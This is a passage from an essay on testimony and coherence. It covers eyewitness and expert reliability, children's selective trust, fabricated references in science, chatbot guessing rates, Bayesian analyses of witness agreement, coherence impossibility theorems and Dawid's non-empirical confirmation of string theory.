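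Witnesses with a poor view rarely make confident identifications. In the experiment, a third of participants made one at 10 feet, but fewer than 3% did at 210 feet, and those few were still right 89% of the time. In a harder experiment by other researchers, only 19 of 1,194 participants made a confident identification at 20 metres, and 63% of the 19 were right. Wixted and Mickes stress how few of these witnesses were confident. Having so few limits the total number of confident mistakes, but a jury usually hears from the witness who was confident, and 63% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only 1.7. With only 19 people, the true figure could be much higher or lower.

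Police also use *showups*, in which they present the suspect alone. Mickes, Amendola and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups*, found that more confident witnesses were more accurate in live showups, both in an experiment with 229 people and in 153 police cases. They judged accuracy in the police cases by the strength of the other evidence against the suspect. In earlier work by other researchers, confident identifications in showups were right only 75% to 90% of the time, and confident mistakes were especially common when the suspect stood beside a police officer as if handcuffed.

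### How children choose whom to trust

Experiments since the 2000s show that small children are choosier about what they believe than Reid thought, at least when two people disagree. He held that they believe nearly everything they hear. In the classic design, described in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, one adult names familiar objects correctly and another names them incorrectly. The two adults then give a new object different names, and preschool children tend to accept the name from the adult who was right before.

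*The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (2019) combines 88 experiments with children aged 3 to 6. Children generally preferred knowledgeable informants and nice ones. When the knowledgeable informant was less pleasant, children aged 4 and over still preferred that person, but 3-year-olds showed no clear preference for knowledge. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014) found that 4- and 5-year-olds believed a confident speaker over a hesitant one. When the confident speaker had been wrong before, older children were more likely than younger ones to side with the hesitant speaker.

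Outside the laboratory, this skill develops later. In *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children*, Mou, Mu and colleagues (2025) had a stranger give children either accurate or inaccurate information. Children of 3 and 4 left with the stranger about as often in both cases, but accuracy affected how often 5- and 6-year-olds did.

These findings weaken the non-reductionist objection that young children have no evidence about whom to trust. But they don't remove the difficulty, since a child can tell that an adult has misnamed a ball only because somebody else has already taught her the word.

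Children have more trouble with reports that share a source. Gelpí, Otsubo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience in Children's Use*, asked 4- and 5-year-olds which of two jars some toys had come from. Several informants favoured one jar after each had seen a different toy or all had seen the same one. The children followed the majority equally often in both cases, although agreement based on a single toy is worth no more than one report. When the children drew evidence themselves that pointed to the other jar, they gave it more weight than it should have under Bayes' rule.

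Adults do better on this task when the shared source is obvious. Otherwise, they often treat several people repeating one source as if each had a separate source, an error psychologists call the *illusion of consensus*.

### Depending on experts

Scientists depend on one another's word as much as anyone does. The American philosopher John Hardwig illustrated this in 1985 with the example of a physics paper on charmed particles that had 99 authors. Some had built equipment, others had collected data, and separate groups had analysed some 2.5 million pictures. No author could have done the whole experiment in a lifetime, and few understood every part of it. Hardwig concluded that either people can know something without having the evidence for it themselves, or only the group knows it.

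Collaborations have since become much larger. In 2015 two teams at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, published a joint estimate of the Higgs boson's mass in a paper with more than 5,000 authors. The paper could not have been written if each author had insisted on checking everyone else's work.

Hardwig thought that a scientist's honesty and competence are part of the evidence, because a physicist who accepts a colleague's measurement relies on the colleague having made it. Norton's empiricist can reply that somebody observed each part of the result. The support does come from those observations, but no individual's justification for the final result consists of them.

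*Peer review*, in which a journal asks a few specialists to assess a paper before publication, adds a check on some of these links. Reviewers can catch a bad statistical method or a conclusion that goes beyond the data. They rarely see the raw data and almost never repeat the experiment, so they have little means of detecting made-up data. They also often miss errors in the paper itself. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the *British Medical Journal* added eight weaknesses to a paper and sent it to the journal's reviewers. On average, the 221 who replied commented on two of the eight.

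### When a consensus counts as one report

Expert consensus is strong evidence when many of the experts would have noticed and spoken up had the claim been false. The American philosopher Alvin Goldman pointed out in 2001 that if a follower would believe whatever his guru said, true or not, the follower's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1. However many such followers agree, they add no evidence to the guru's own word. A follower who would reject at least some of the guru's mistakes does add evidence, even if he has done no research himself.

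Experts who agree are usually neither fully independent nor merely repeating each other. Doctors who recommend a drug because they have read the same trial are mostly passing on one result, though some will have looked for flaws in it. If several trials by separate teams gave similar results, the consensus rests on several reports. So it helps to ask where the experts got their information, as well as how many agree.

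The American neurologist Steven Greenberg traced one such consensus in 2009. Many researchers accepted that a protein called β amyloid damages muscle in patients with inclusion body myositis, a wasting disease. Greenberg mapped 675 citations among 242 papers that discussed the claim. Papers with no data of their own on the question had spread the claim widely, and authors seldom cited the studies that weakened it. Some cited a hypothesis as if it were fact. A reader who judged the evidence by the number of papers would have greatly overestimated it.

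### Organised fraud and invented references

*Paper mills* are businesses that mass-produce poor or fabricated papers and sell places on the author list. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, estimate that the number of suspected paper-mill products doubles every 1.5 years, while the scientific literature doubles every 15. Some of the suspected papers may be genuine, and some of the apparent growth could reflect better detection.

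Some scientific fraud also appears to be coordinated. At the journal *PLOS ONE*, 0.25% of the editors had handled 30.2% of the articles that the journal later retracted, and there are networks of papers that share duplicated images. Coordinated fraud is worse for readers than the same number of isolated frauds, because ten papers by apparently separate teams may all come from one business and support the same result. Ten dishonest scientists working alone would be unlikely to invent the same result.

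A reference is itself a small piece of testimony, since it tells the reader that a certain source exists and supports the point. Anyone can check one in a minute, but few readers do. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues used AI to audit almost 2.5 million biomedical papers for *The Lancet*. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the share of papers citing at least one source that doesn't exist:

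| Year of publication | Papers with an invented reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| 2026 (first seven weeks) | 1 in 277 |

Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026) reports an audit that found 4,046 invented references among 97.1 million, or about one in 24,000. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, as AI writing tools spread. A reference picked at random still almost certainly exists. But a paper with one invented reference probably has other unchecked passages, since its authors evidently cited at least one source they hadn't read, and neither the reviewers nor the editors noticed.

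Naddaf and Quill, in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, describe how Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who hunts for fabricated papers, learned that a dental journal had cited him for a paper whose title he didn't recognise, though it resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. They report an analysis suggesting that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 may contain invalid references generated by AI. Invented references also got past reviewers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and the preprint server arXiv now threatens a one-year ban for authors who submit them, according to The Decoder.

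### Answers from AI systems

People now often ask chatbots questions they would once have asked another person. Whether the answers count as testimony depends on how testimony is defined. Fricker defines it as a serious assertion meant to inform, and it is unclear whether a language model means anything by its output. On Moran's assurance view, a speaker has to take responsibility for the truth of what they say. A model can't do that, though the company that runs it could.

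Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller suggested in 2020 that some machine output is *quasi-testimony*, which resembles testimony in how people use it but doesn't need a speaker with intentions. If Lackey is right about Stella, the creationist teacher, a lack of beliefs wouldn't by itself stop people learning from a model.

A chatbot's answer about the distance to the Moon depends mostly on what people have written about the Moon, whereas a thermometer's reading depends on the temperature. Much of the answer's support therefore comes from human testimony, even if the chatbot is classed as an instrument and its answer is not itself testimony. The comparison with an instrument fits better when a chatbot runs a calculation. In either case, a user needs to know how likely the chatbot is to give the same answer if that answer is false.

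A model's reliability depends partly on how often it guesses when it doesn't know the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the firm counts the share it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, from late October, reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

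These rates leave out the questions that a model gets right, so they aren't overall error rates. Suppose that two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Of the remaining 400, one answers 59% wrongly instead of declining to answer, which adds 236 wrong answers. The other does so for 4%, which adds 16. The first model's answers are then right 72% of the time and the second's 97% of the time, although both models give the same number of correct answers.

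An eyewitness's hesitation, like Jennifer Thompson's, is a strong clue to how reliable the testimony is. Users of a language model get no such warning when it guesses as fluently as it states facts. Asking it again is a weak check, because the model can repeat its mistake.

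## Coherence: when beliefs and reports support one another

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can look for a separate source that agrees with it, or check whether it fits with other things they know. *Coherentism* is the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. Laurence BonJour, who later defended a priori reason, gave coherentism its best-known modern defence in 1985. He applied it only to empirical beliefs.

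### The regress of reasons

Suppose somebody believes that tomorrow is Wednesday because today is Tuesday. They may believe it is Tuesday because of the date on a newspaper, and trust the newspaper for some further reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* describes three ways such a series of reasons could go. It could end in a belief that needs no support from other beliefs, as *foundationalists* think. It could go on for ever. Or it could return to a belief already in the series.

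A chain of reasons that returns to an earlier belief looks like arguing in a circle. BonJour answered that coherence justifies a whole system of beliefs first, and that a single belief is justified by belonging to such a system. On his view, reasons don't run in a line from one belief to the next. Coherentists compare beliefs to the bricks in an arch, which hold one another up. Critics reply that the reasoning is still circular, but they need to explain why mutual support is a fault, not just assume it.

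Coherence in this sense requires more than consistency. In *Coherence*, Worsnip notes that the belief that the cat has muddy paws fits better with the belief that it has been outside than with the belief that it hasn't, though neither pair is contradictory. For BonJour, a system of beliefs must be consistent to be coherent. It is more coherent the more its beliefs support one another, and less coherent if it splits into unconnected parts or contains unexplained anomalies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* points out that BonJour gave no rule for combining these standards when they conflict.

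### What connects a coherent system to the world

According to the *isolation objection*, coherence concerns only how beliefs relate to one another, so it gives no reason to think that they match anything outside them. The *alternative systems objection* is that for any coherent system there could be another that is equally coherent and contradicts it. If coherence were enough for justification, someone who believed every word of a coherent novel could be as justified as a careful historian, even though the novel's events never happened.

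Most coherentists answer by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience. BonJour gives this role to "cognitively spontaneous" beliefs, which people form without inference, such as the belief that there is a red book on the desk. He required a justified system to contain laws on which many kinds of spontaneous belief are reliable. People who believed a novel would then soon find that it conflicted with what they saw out of the window. Susan Haack, a British philosopher, compares justification to solving a crossword, where an answer has to fit its clue as well as the answers that cross it.

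This reply raises the question of why spontaneous beliefs should have any credibility. If they have some independently of how they fit together, the theory becomes *weak foundationalism*, on which coherence only strengthens existing support. If they have none, it is unclear how collecting more of them would connect the system to the world. Philosophers have tried to settle the matter by comparing beliefs with witnesses.

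### Agreement between independent witnesses

The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story can make it highly probable, even if each report alone is weak evidence. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects for a robbery, one of whom is Smith. Each witness names the culprit half the time and otherwise picks evenly among the other nine. If Smith is guilty, the probability that a witness names him is 1/2. If he is innocent, it is 1/18, because she is wrong half the time and names Smith in one-ninth of those cases. Her report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 9, the same as the medical test described earlier.

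The prior odds are also the same, so one report naming Smith raises the probability of his guilt from 10% to 50%. A second, independent report raises it to 90%, and a third to about 99%.

If the second witness only copied the first, the probability would stay at 50%, as with a laboratory that rereads the same sample. If the witnesses picked names at random, each would name Smith one time in ten whether or not he was guilty, and the probability would stay at 10% no matter how many agreed.

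Reports are weaker evidence if mistakes tend to favour one answer, as with Laplace's witness who had bet on 79. If Smith has a criminal record, and half of all mistaken witnesses name him when he is innocent, the likelihood ratio of each report falls to 2. Two reports then raise the probability of his guilt only to 31%, even though the witnesses are independent.

The witnesses are *conditionally independent*, meaning that their reports are linked only through whether Smith is guilty. One report still helps predict the other. Once the first witness has named Smith, the chance that the second will name him rises from 10% to about 28%, because Smith is now more likely to be guilty. But someone who already knew whether Smith was guilty would learn nothing about the second report from hearing the first.

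Lewis wanted to explain why people may trust their memories, which fit together more loosely than identical reports do. Roche, in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, quotes an example from James Van Cleve. Someone seems to remember a commotion in the night, the smell of a skunk, and reports of a skunk in the neighbourhood, and now sees that the dustbin has been knocked over. Together these make it likely that a skunk came.

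Memories are rarely independent, however. If hearing about the skunk made this person "remember" the smell, that memory adds little evidence. In a review of Erik Olsson's book *Against Coherence*, Huemer (2006) notes that remembering one thing makes people more likely to remember others that fit it. Many of a person's beliefs may influence one another in the same way, so the coherence of one person's beliefs is usually weaker evidence than the agreement of separate witnesses.

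### Witnesses with no credibility of their own

Lewis held that agreement among reports matters only if each has at least a little credibility of its own. BonJour replied that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required". He thought that enough agreement among independent witnesses would leave the truth of their reports as the only available explanation, even if they were known to be habitual liars.

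Probability theory supports Lewis if we define a report with no credibility as one that leaves the probability of the claim unchanged. Michael Huemer proved this in 1997 for two witnesses who say the same thing, and Olsson's *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (2002) extended the result to witnesses who say different things. Let *A* be the claim and *E*₁ and *E*₂ the two reports.

1. If *E*₁ leaves the probability of *A* unchanged, it must be equally probable whether *A* is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The same goes for *E*₂.
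2. If the reports are conditionally independent, the probability of getting both when *A* is true is the product of their separate probabilities when *A* is true. The same rule holds when *A* is false.
3. The likelihood ratio of the two reports together is therefore the product of their separate ratios:

$$\frac{P(E_1, E_2 \mid A)}{P(E_1, E_2 \mid \text{not-}A)} = \frac{P(E_1 \mid A)}{P(E_1 \mid \text{not-}A)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid A)}{P(E_2 \mid \text{not-}A)} = 1 \times 1 = 1$$

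4. By Bayes' rule, the odds on *A* stay where they were. Another report of the same kind multiplies them by 1 again, so twenty witnesses do no more than one.

This can seem hard to believe if we imagine twenty witnesses, each as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller, who independently name Smith. Smith almost certainly did it, but these witnesses do have credibility, because each names the culprit half the time, like the witnesses in the earlier calculation. There are nine ways to lie and only one way to tell the truth, so a witness with no credibility must be nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller.

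BonJour may have meant something weaker. Roche, in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, reads him as saying that a report lacks credibility when it is no more likely to be true than false. On that reading he was right. If each witness names the culprit only 20% of the time, one report naming Smith is still 80% likely to be wrong. But its likelihood ratio is 2.25, and six independent reports naming him would make him about 94% likely to be guilty. If the witnesses always lied, however, their agreement would prove Smith innocent.

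The proof doesn't refute coherentism by itself, because a belief can have credibility without being justified. Roche uses BonJour's example of Norman, who has a reliable power of clairvoyance but no reason to think so. His clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York. His believing this makes it more probable, yet coherentists say the belief is unjustified, because nothing else he believes supports it. They can say the same about a single spontaneous belief. This reply is consistent, but it means that the reliability of the senses connects the system to the world, and coherence can only increase the credibility they provide. BonJour later became a foundationalist.

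In *Coherence & Confirmation*, Poston (2021) defends BonJour with a true story. He saw an odd shadow in his young son's bedroom one night and dismissed it. A day later the boy said something like "snake", and a few days after that his sister, who often made things up, said "Oh, it's a snake". The three events suddenly fitted together, and a search of the room turned up a snake. Poston says that none of the events had moved him by itself, and that their coherence led him to see that all three were evidence.

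Poston compares this with tossing a coin that everybody takes to be fair and getting 723 heads in 1,000 tosses. Someone who gave "the coin is fair" a probability of exactly 1 could never learn otherwise by Bayes' rule, so Poston proposes that people should sometimes revise such assumptions. That policy is sensible, but nobody should have given the assumption a probability of 1. Children are probably at least slightly more likely to say "snake" when there is a snake, so the story seems to involve three reports with a little credibility each, which is what Lewis required.

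Huemer himself later decided that his proof had been unfair to coherentists. In Huemer's *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, he replaces both assumptions. Instead of full conditional independence, he asks only that, once one witness has asserted the claim, the other is more likely to agree if it is true than if it is false. And he says that a report has no credibility of its own if it leaves the probability unchanged when the other witness *doesn't* back it up. These invented figures for 200 cases meet both conditions:

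| | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Both witnesses assert it | 40 | 10 |
| Only the first does | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second does | 10 | 10 |
| Neither does | 40 | 70 |

The claim starts at 50%, stays at 50% if only one witness asserts it, and rises to 80% if both do. So agreement can support a claim even when neither report has any credibility of its own in Huemer's sense. But someone who has heard the first witness and doesn't yet know what the second will say should be 71% confident, because the claim is true in 50 of the 70 cases in which the first witness asserts it. Her report therefore does have credibility under the older definition. Huemer still finds coherentism implausible for other reasons.

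Duddy (2013), in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, shows that the proof also fails when witnesses agree on incidental details. If two people name Smith and both mention that he dropped a green glove, their reports are linked through the glove as well as his guilt. Detectives value such agreement because two people guessing would hardly ever invent the same glove.

### Measuring coherence

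Philosophers need a way to measure coherence before they can ask whether more of it makes truth more probable. Lewis called a set of claims coherent if each becomes more probable when the others are assumed. Luc Bovens and Olsson found a set that passes this test but whose claims don't fit together. In a certain town, all and only the students like parties, all and only the people in their eighties watch birds, and very few people in their eighties are students. The claims are that a murder suspect is a student, likes parties, is in his eighties and watches birds. Each claim is certain given the others, but someone in his eighties who watches birds is very unlikely to be a student who likes parties.

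Olsson and David Glass independently proposed measuring *overlap*, which is the probability that both claims are true as a share of the probability that at least one is:

$$\text{overlap}(A,B) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A \text{ or } B)}$$

Tomoji Shogenji's measure, from 1999, compares the probability that both are true with what it would be if the claims had nothing to do with each other:

$$\text{Shogenji}(A,B) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A) \times P(B)}$$

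A value of 1 means that the claims are unrelated, and a higher value means that they support each other. With ten equally likely suspects, the two measures give these results:

| What the two witnesses say | Probability that both are right | Overlap | Shogenji |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say "Smith" | 10% | 1 | 10 |
| Both say "Smith, Jones or Brown" | 30% | 1 | 3.3 |
| One says "Smith or Jones", the other "Smith or Brown" | 10% | 0.33 | 2.5 |

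Overlap gives every case of perfect agreement the same value. Shogenji's measure gives a higher value to agreement on something specific, and that value rises to 100 if a third witness also says "Smith". Olsson suggested that overlap measures how much people agree, while Shogenji's measure better shows how striking their agreement is.

### Tweety the penguin

In 1994 Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that a more coherent set of beliefs can be less likely to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their argument with Tweety. Jane says that Tweety is a bird, and Carl says that Tweety can't fly. These claims fit together badly until Rick says that Tweety is a penguin. The three claims are more coherent than the original two but less probable, because every extra claim is another chance to be wrong.

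Suppose that Tweety is one of 1,000 animals in a zoo, of which 900 are flightless animals that aren't birds, 96 are birds that can fly, three are penguins and one is an ostrich. Adding "Tweety is a penguin" to "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety can't fly" raises Shogenji's measure of coherence from about 0.04 to 11, but lowers the probability that all the claims are true from 4 to 3 in 1,000.

Bovens and Olsson replied in 2002 that we should instead compare how probable the claims are given the reports, because people who believe the claims have heard the reports. Olsson (2018), in *Bayesian Epistemology*, sets out their reply. Suppose each informant makes a claim 90% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false, independently of the others. After Jane and Carl have spoken, one of them is probably mistaken, and there is only a 3.5% chance that both are right. After Rick has spoken,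 there is a 19% chance that all three are right. His report supports both of the others, and this raises the probability by more than the added claim lowers it.

Klein and Warfield were right that the shorter story is still slightly more probable than the longer one (20% against 19%) once all three reports are in. Adding a claim can raise a story's probability only if new evidence, such as a report, comes with it.

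### The impossibility theorems

Olsson asked in 2002 whether any measure of coherence is *truth-conducive*, meaning that the more coherent of two sets of reports is always more likely to be true, other things being equal. The witnesses must be conditionally independent, and each must have some credibility without being perfectly reliable. They must also be equally reliable in both sets, since otherwise the less coherent set might be more probable just because it came from better witnesses.

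Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that no measure passes this test. They hold fixed the reliability of the witnesses and the prior probability that the whole story is true. Their proof uses pairs of stories, each with three claims, whose order depends on how reliable the witnesses are. In the following pair, the claims in the clustered story tend to be false together, while the claims in the scattered story are usually a mixture of true and false:

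| | Clustered story | Scattered story |
|---|---|---|
| *Before any reports* | | |
| All three claims true | 5% | 5% |
| Exactly one false | 30% | 20% |
| Exactly two false | 10% | 70% |
| All three false | 55% | 5% |
| *Probability that all three are true after three reports* | | |
| Each report has a likelihood ratio of 2 | 17% | 15% |
| Each report has a likelihood ratio of 10 | 61% | 65% |

With good witnesses, the main danger is that exactly one of them is wrong, which is more likely in the clustered story. With poor witnesses, two could easily be wrong, which is much more likely in the scattered story. A measure of coherence depends only on how the claims are related, so it must rank the stories the same way whether the witnesses are good or poor. If it ranks the clustered story higher, good witnesses provide a counterexample, and if it ranks the scattered story higher, poor witnesses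 do. Ranking them equal also fails, because Bovens and Hartmann require equally coherent stories to be equally probable.

Olsson published a different proof in 2005, in which two witnesses make the same claim. Nobody knows whether they are perfectly reliable or are picking answers at random, and he holds fixed the initial probability that they are reliable. Unlike Bovens and Hartmann, he lets the prior probability of the claim vary. Poston's account of this model gives a formula for how probable the claim is after both reports. If *p* is its prior probability and *r* is the probability that both witnesses are reliable, the result is

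$$\frac{r + (1-r)p^2}{r + (1-r)p}$$

Suppose the witnesses agree on one of ten suspects in one case and on one of two suspects in another. If *r* is 10%, their claim is 57% probable with ten suspects and 59% with two. If *r* is 50%, it is 92% probable with ten suspects and 83% with two. Any measure that ranks one agreement above the other is therefore wrong for some value of *r*. Olsson proved that a measure can avoid all such errors only by giving the same value to every case of two witnesses agreeing.

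Overlap does give them all the same value, but it fails when the number of witnesses varies. In Olsson's example, two people report that a die came up one. In another case, 99 people report a one, and one person reports a one or a two. The hundred reports are much better evidence, even though they don't agree perfectly, as the two do.

These theorems show that nobody can tell how probable a story is, or even which of two stories is more probable, just by examining how well the parts of each fit together. One also has to know something about the sources. The theorems do not show that agreement is worthless, and the calculation about Smith is still correct.

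### What coherence can still indicate

Some philosophers reject the conditions under which the theorems compare stories. Huemer argues that other things are equal only if each claim has the same prior probability in both stories. The stories in the table above don't meet this condition, because the average prior probability of a claim is 42% in the scattered story and 28% in the clustered one. If the prior probability of every claim is fixed, the proof of the theorem no longer works, and Huemer notes that a higher value on Shogenji's measure then means a more probable story. But this is partly true by definition, because with those probabilities fixed, Shogenji's measure is just the probability that all the claims are true, multiplied by a constant.

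Huemer has a better objection to the assumption that coherence depends only on the content of the reports. An improbable story becomes no more credible when one witness repeats it, but much more credible when two witnesses tell it independently. The content is the same in both cases, so a measure based only on content can't distinguish them. Huemer accepts the theorems' main lesson, that the sources matter, and makes it part of the meaning of "coherence".

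Bovens and Hartmann draw a more moderate conclusion from their result. *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* identifies several assumptions behind the idea of a coherence measure, including that any two sets of information can be ranked. Hartmann and Bovens (2005) argue that coherence has several components that no single number can combine. On this view, some stories are more coherent than others, but pairs like the clustered and scattered stories cannot be ranked against each other.

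Staffan Angere used computer simulations in 2007 and 2008 to find out how often measures of coherence give the wrong result. For almost all of the established measures, the more coherent of two sets was usually also the more probable, though some measures did better than others. Coherence is therefore still a useful rule of thumb, but how useful depends on whether the simulated cases resemble real ones, in which somebody may have made a false story coherent on purpose.

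Coherence can also be a sign that the sources are reliable, as Olsson and Schubert's *Reliability conducive measures of coherence* (2007) proposes. Suppose that in Olsson's model there are ten suspects and a 10% chance that the two witnesses are reliable. If both name Smith, that chance rises to 53%, because two people picking at random would both name him only once in a hundred times. With only two suspects, it would rise only to 18%. Shogenji's measure correctly ranks the testimony as more coherent when there are ten suspects. But Stefan Schubert later proved that no measure of coherence tracks reliability in general.

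*Why Coherence Matters* (Hartmann and Trpin, 2023) proposes a new measure of coherence that tracks truth better than its rivals. Hartmann and Trpin argue that coherence is probably the best guide people have when more direct evidence is unavailable. That seems reasonable, provided the reports or beliefs have some credibility and do not all come from the same source.

### Why a good story seems more probable than it is

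People often treat a coherent story as probable even when nobody has reported it. In an experiment published in 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second answer.

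This is the *conjunction fallacy*. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second answer can't be more probable than the first. If 20 of 1,000 women like Linda were bank tellers, and 18 of those 20 were feminists, the probabilities would be 2% and 1.8%. The feminist detail makes the story fit the description better without making it more likely.

Some of the students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman therefore tried the wording "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% still chose the conjunction. Experts made the same mistake. In 1982 one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and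 the two countries would then break off relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14% and the second's was 0.47%, although an invasion was only one of the ways a break could have come about.

Vincenzo Crupi, Branden Fitelson and Katya Tentori suggested in 2008 that people judge how strongly the evidence supports each statement instead of how probable the statement is. Linda's description does support "feminist bank teller" more than "bank teller", in the sense that it raises its probability by a larger factor. This would make the mistake easier to understand, but anyone betting on Linda's job or preparing for a diplomatic crisis needs the probability.

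People judge more coherently when they count cases than when they estimate percentages. Tversky and Kahneman asked people about a health survey of men in British Columbia. When they asked for percentages, about two-thirds of respondents gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack, even though the second group includes the first. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only a quarter made this error.

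## Confidence in scientific theories that have not been tested

Some physicists are very confident in theories that nobody has tested, partly because the theories fit so well with everything else they know. The best-known case is string theory, which replaces point-like particles with tiny vibrating strings. Different vibrations would appear as different particles, including one that carries gravity. The theory's most distinctive effects should appear near the Planck energy, about 10¹⁵ times the energy of particle collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. The theory is also unfinished, and *Realism and Ontology in Quantum Mechanics and String Theory* (2025) notes that nobody knows its fundamental equations of motion.

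String theory has not been tested, but Joseph Polchinski, a leading string theorist, put the probability that it is correct at 98.5%. Rovelli (2016), in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, cites that figure with disbelief. Rovelli, who works on loop quantum gravity, a rival theory, agrees that trusting theories before they are tested is an ordinary part of science. Johannes Kepler trusted Copernicus's model of the solar system before its predictions were better than Ptolemy's, and Einstein trusted general relativity before astronomers measured how much the Sun bends starlight. Rovelli and Polchinski disagree about how much confidence is justified before a theory is tested.

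### Dawid's three arguments

In *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017), the philosopher Richard Dawid defends three arguments for trusting an untested theory, which he first set out in a 2013 book on string theory.

According to the *no-alternatives argument*, a theory gains support if scientists have searched hard for another solution to the same problem and found none. For example, when physicists apply the usual methods of particle physics to gravity, they get infinities that they can't remove. Many string theorists say that replacing point particles with strings is the only way to avoid this while keeping the principles that have worked so far.

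A theory can also have *unexpected explanatory coherence*, meaning that it explains things nobody designed it to explain. String theory began in the late 1960s as a description of the force that holds atomic nuclei together, and physicists were surprised to find that one of the string's vibrations behaves like a carrier of gravity. In 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa counted the string states that could make up certain black holes. The entropy they calculated from this count matched the value given by a formula that physicists had derived by quite different reasoning in the 1970s. Unlike the measures of coherence between reports, this argument depends on the explanations coming after the theory.

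The *meta-inductive argument* is based on the success of similar theories. Physicists built the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces other than gravity, using principles that string theory extends. Experiments then found one particle after another that the Standard Model had predicted.

Dawid accepts that none of these arguments is strong by itself. Physicists may have found no rival theories because they weren't clever enough. A new theory may be unlike the old ones that succeeded, and unexpected connections may come from links between the problems themselves. But he thinks the arguments can make up for one another's weaknesses. For example, if physicists regularly overlooked better theories, the ones they chose would not have kept passing tests. This record supports string theory only if physicists understand it about as well as they understood its predecessors, and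 Dawid relies on the unexpected connections to show that they do.

### Why Dawid counts this as observation

Dawid gives these arguments more weight than appeals to a theory's elegance or to a famous physicist's gut feeling. Nobody has a clear way to measure elegance, and anyone who argues from it must assume that nature favours elegant theories. Dawid's arguments start from facts about the research process that could have been otherwise. For example, physicists might have found ten good rivals to string theory, or experiments might have refuted the Standard Model in the 1980s.

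He calls this support "non-empirical" because string theory doesn't predict these facts. The evidence is empirical in the ordinary sense, but it concerns physicists rather than strings. An empiricist can therefore accept all three arguments without conceding that reason alone can support a claim about nature.

Dawid compares this support for untested theories with testimony. Seeing for oneself is the best way to check a report, but enough reliable reports can justify taking a fact for granted. How far to trust untested theories likewise depends on how often such trust has turned out well. He doesn't think such support has ever been enough to settle a question in any science.

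### How a failed search can support a theory

A theory doesn't predict that scientists will fail to find rivals to it, so there is no obvious likelihood ratio for that failure. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, solve this problem by introducing the unknown number of rivals that exist. A rival must meet the same theoretical requirements, fit the existing data and make different predictions about future experiments. The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that somebody would have found one, and the less likely it is that the existing theory is correct. A failed search therefore suggests that there are few rivals, which supports the theory.

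Suppose there is a 30% chance that rivals are few. The theory has an 80% chance of being right if they are few and a 10% chance if they are many. A search finds nothing 90% of the time if rivals are few and 40% of the time if they are many. These invented figures give the following results for 1,000 cases:

| | Few rivals exist | Many rivals exist |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 300 | 700 |
| The search finds none | 270 | 280 |
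| The search finds none and the theory is right | 216 | 28 |

Before the search for rival theories, the theory is 31% likely to be right. If the search finds none, the probability rises to 44% (244 of 550 cases). But if the search would find none 80% of the time even when there are many rivals, the probability rises only to 33%. With these figures, no failed search could raise the probability above 80%, because the theory may be wrong even if it has few rivals.

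Dawid and colleagues prove that a failed search for rivals always gives a theory some support, under a few assumptions. They assume that the search bears on the theory only through the number of rivals, that nobody is certain this number is infinite, and that the number affects both the theory's chances and the outcome of the search. They also assume that the difficulty of the problem is unrelated to the number of rivals, though *A note on “The no alternatives argument”* (2014) shows that the theorem doesn't need this.

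They add that a failed search for rival theories is also evidence that the problem is hard. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the problem is hard, and that when a theory has many rivals, a search fails 80% of the time if the problem is hard and 40% of the time if it is not. A failed search then raises confidence in the theory from 31% to 37%, and the probability that the problem is hard from 50% to 60%. Similarly, when computer scientists failed to find a faster method for 3SUM, the reason could have been that none existed or that one was hard to find.

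### Objections to the model

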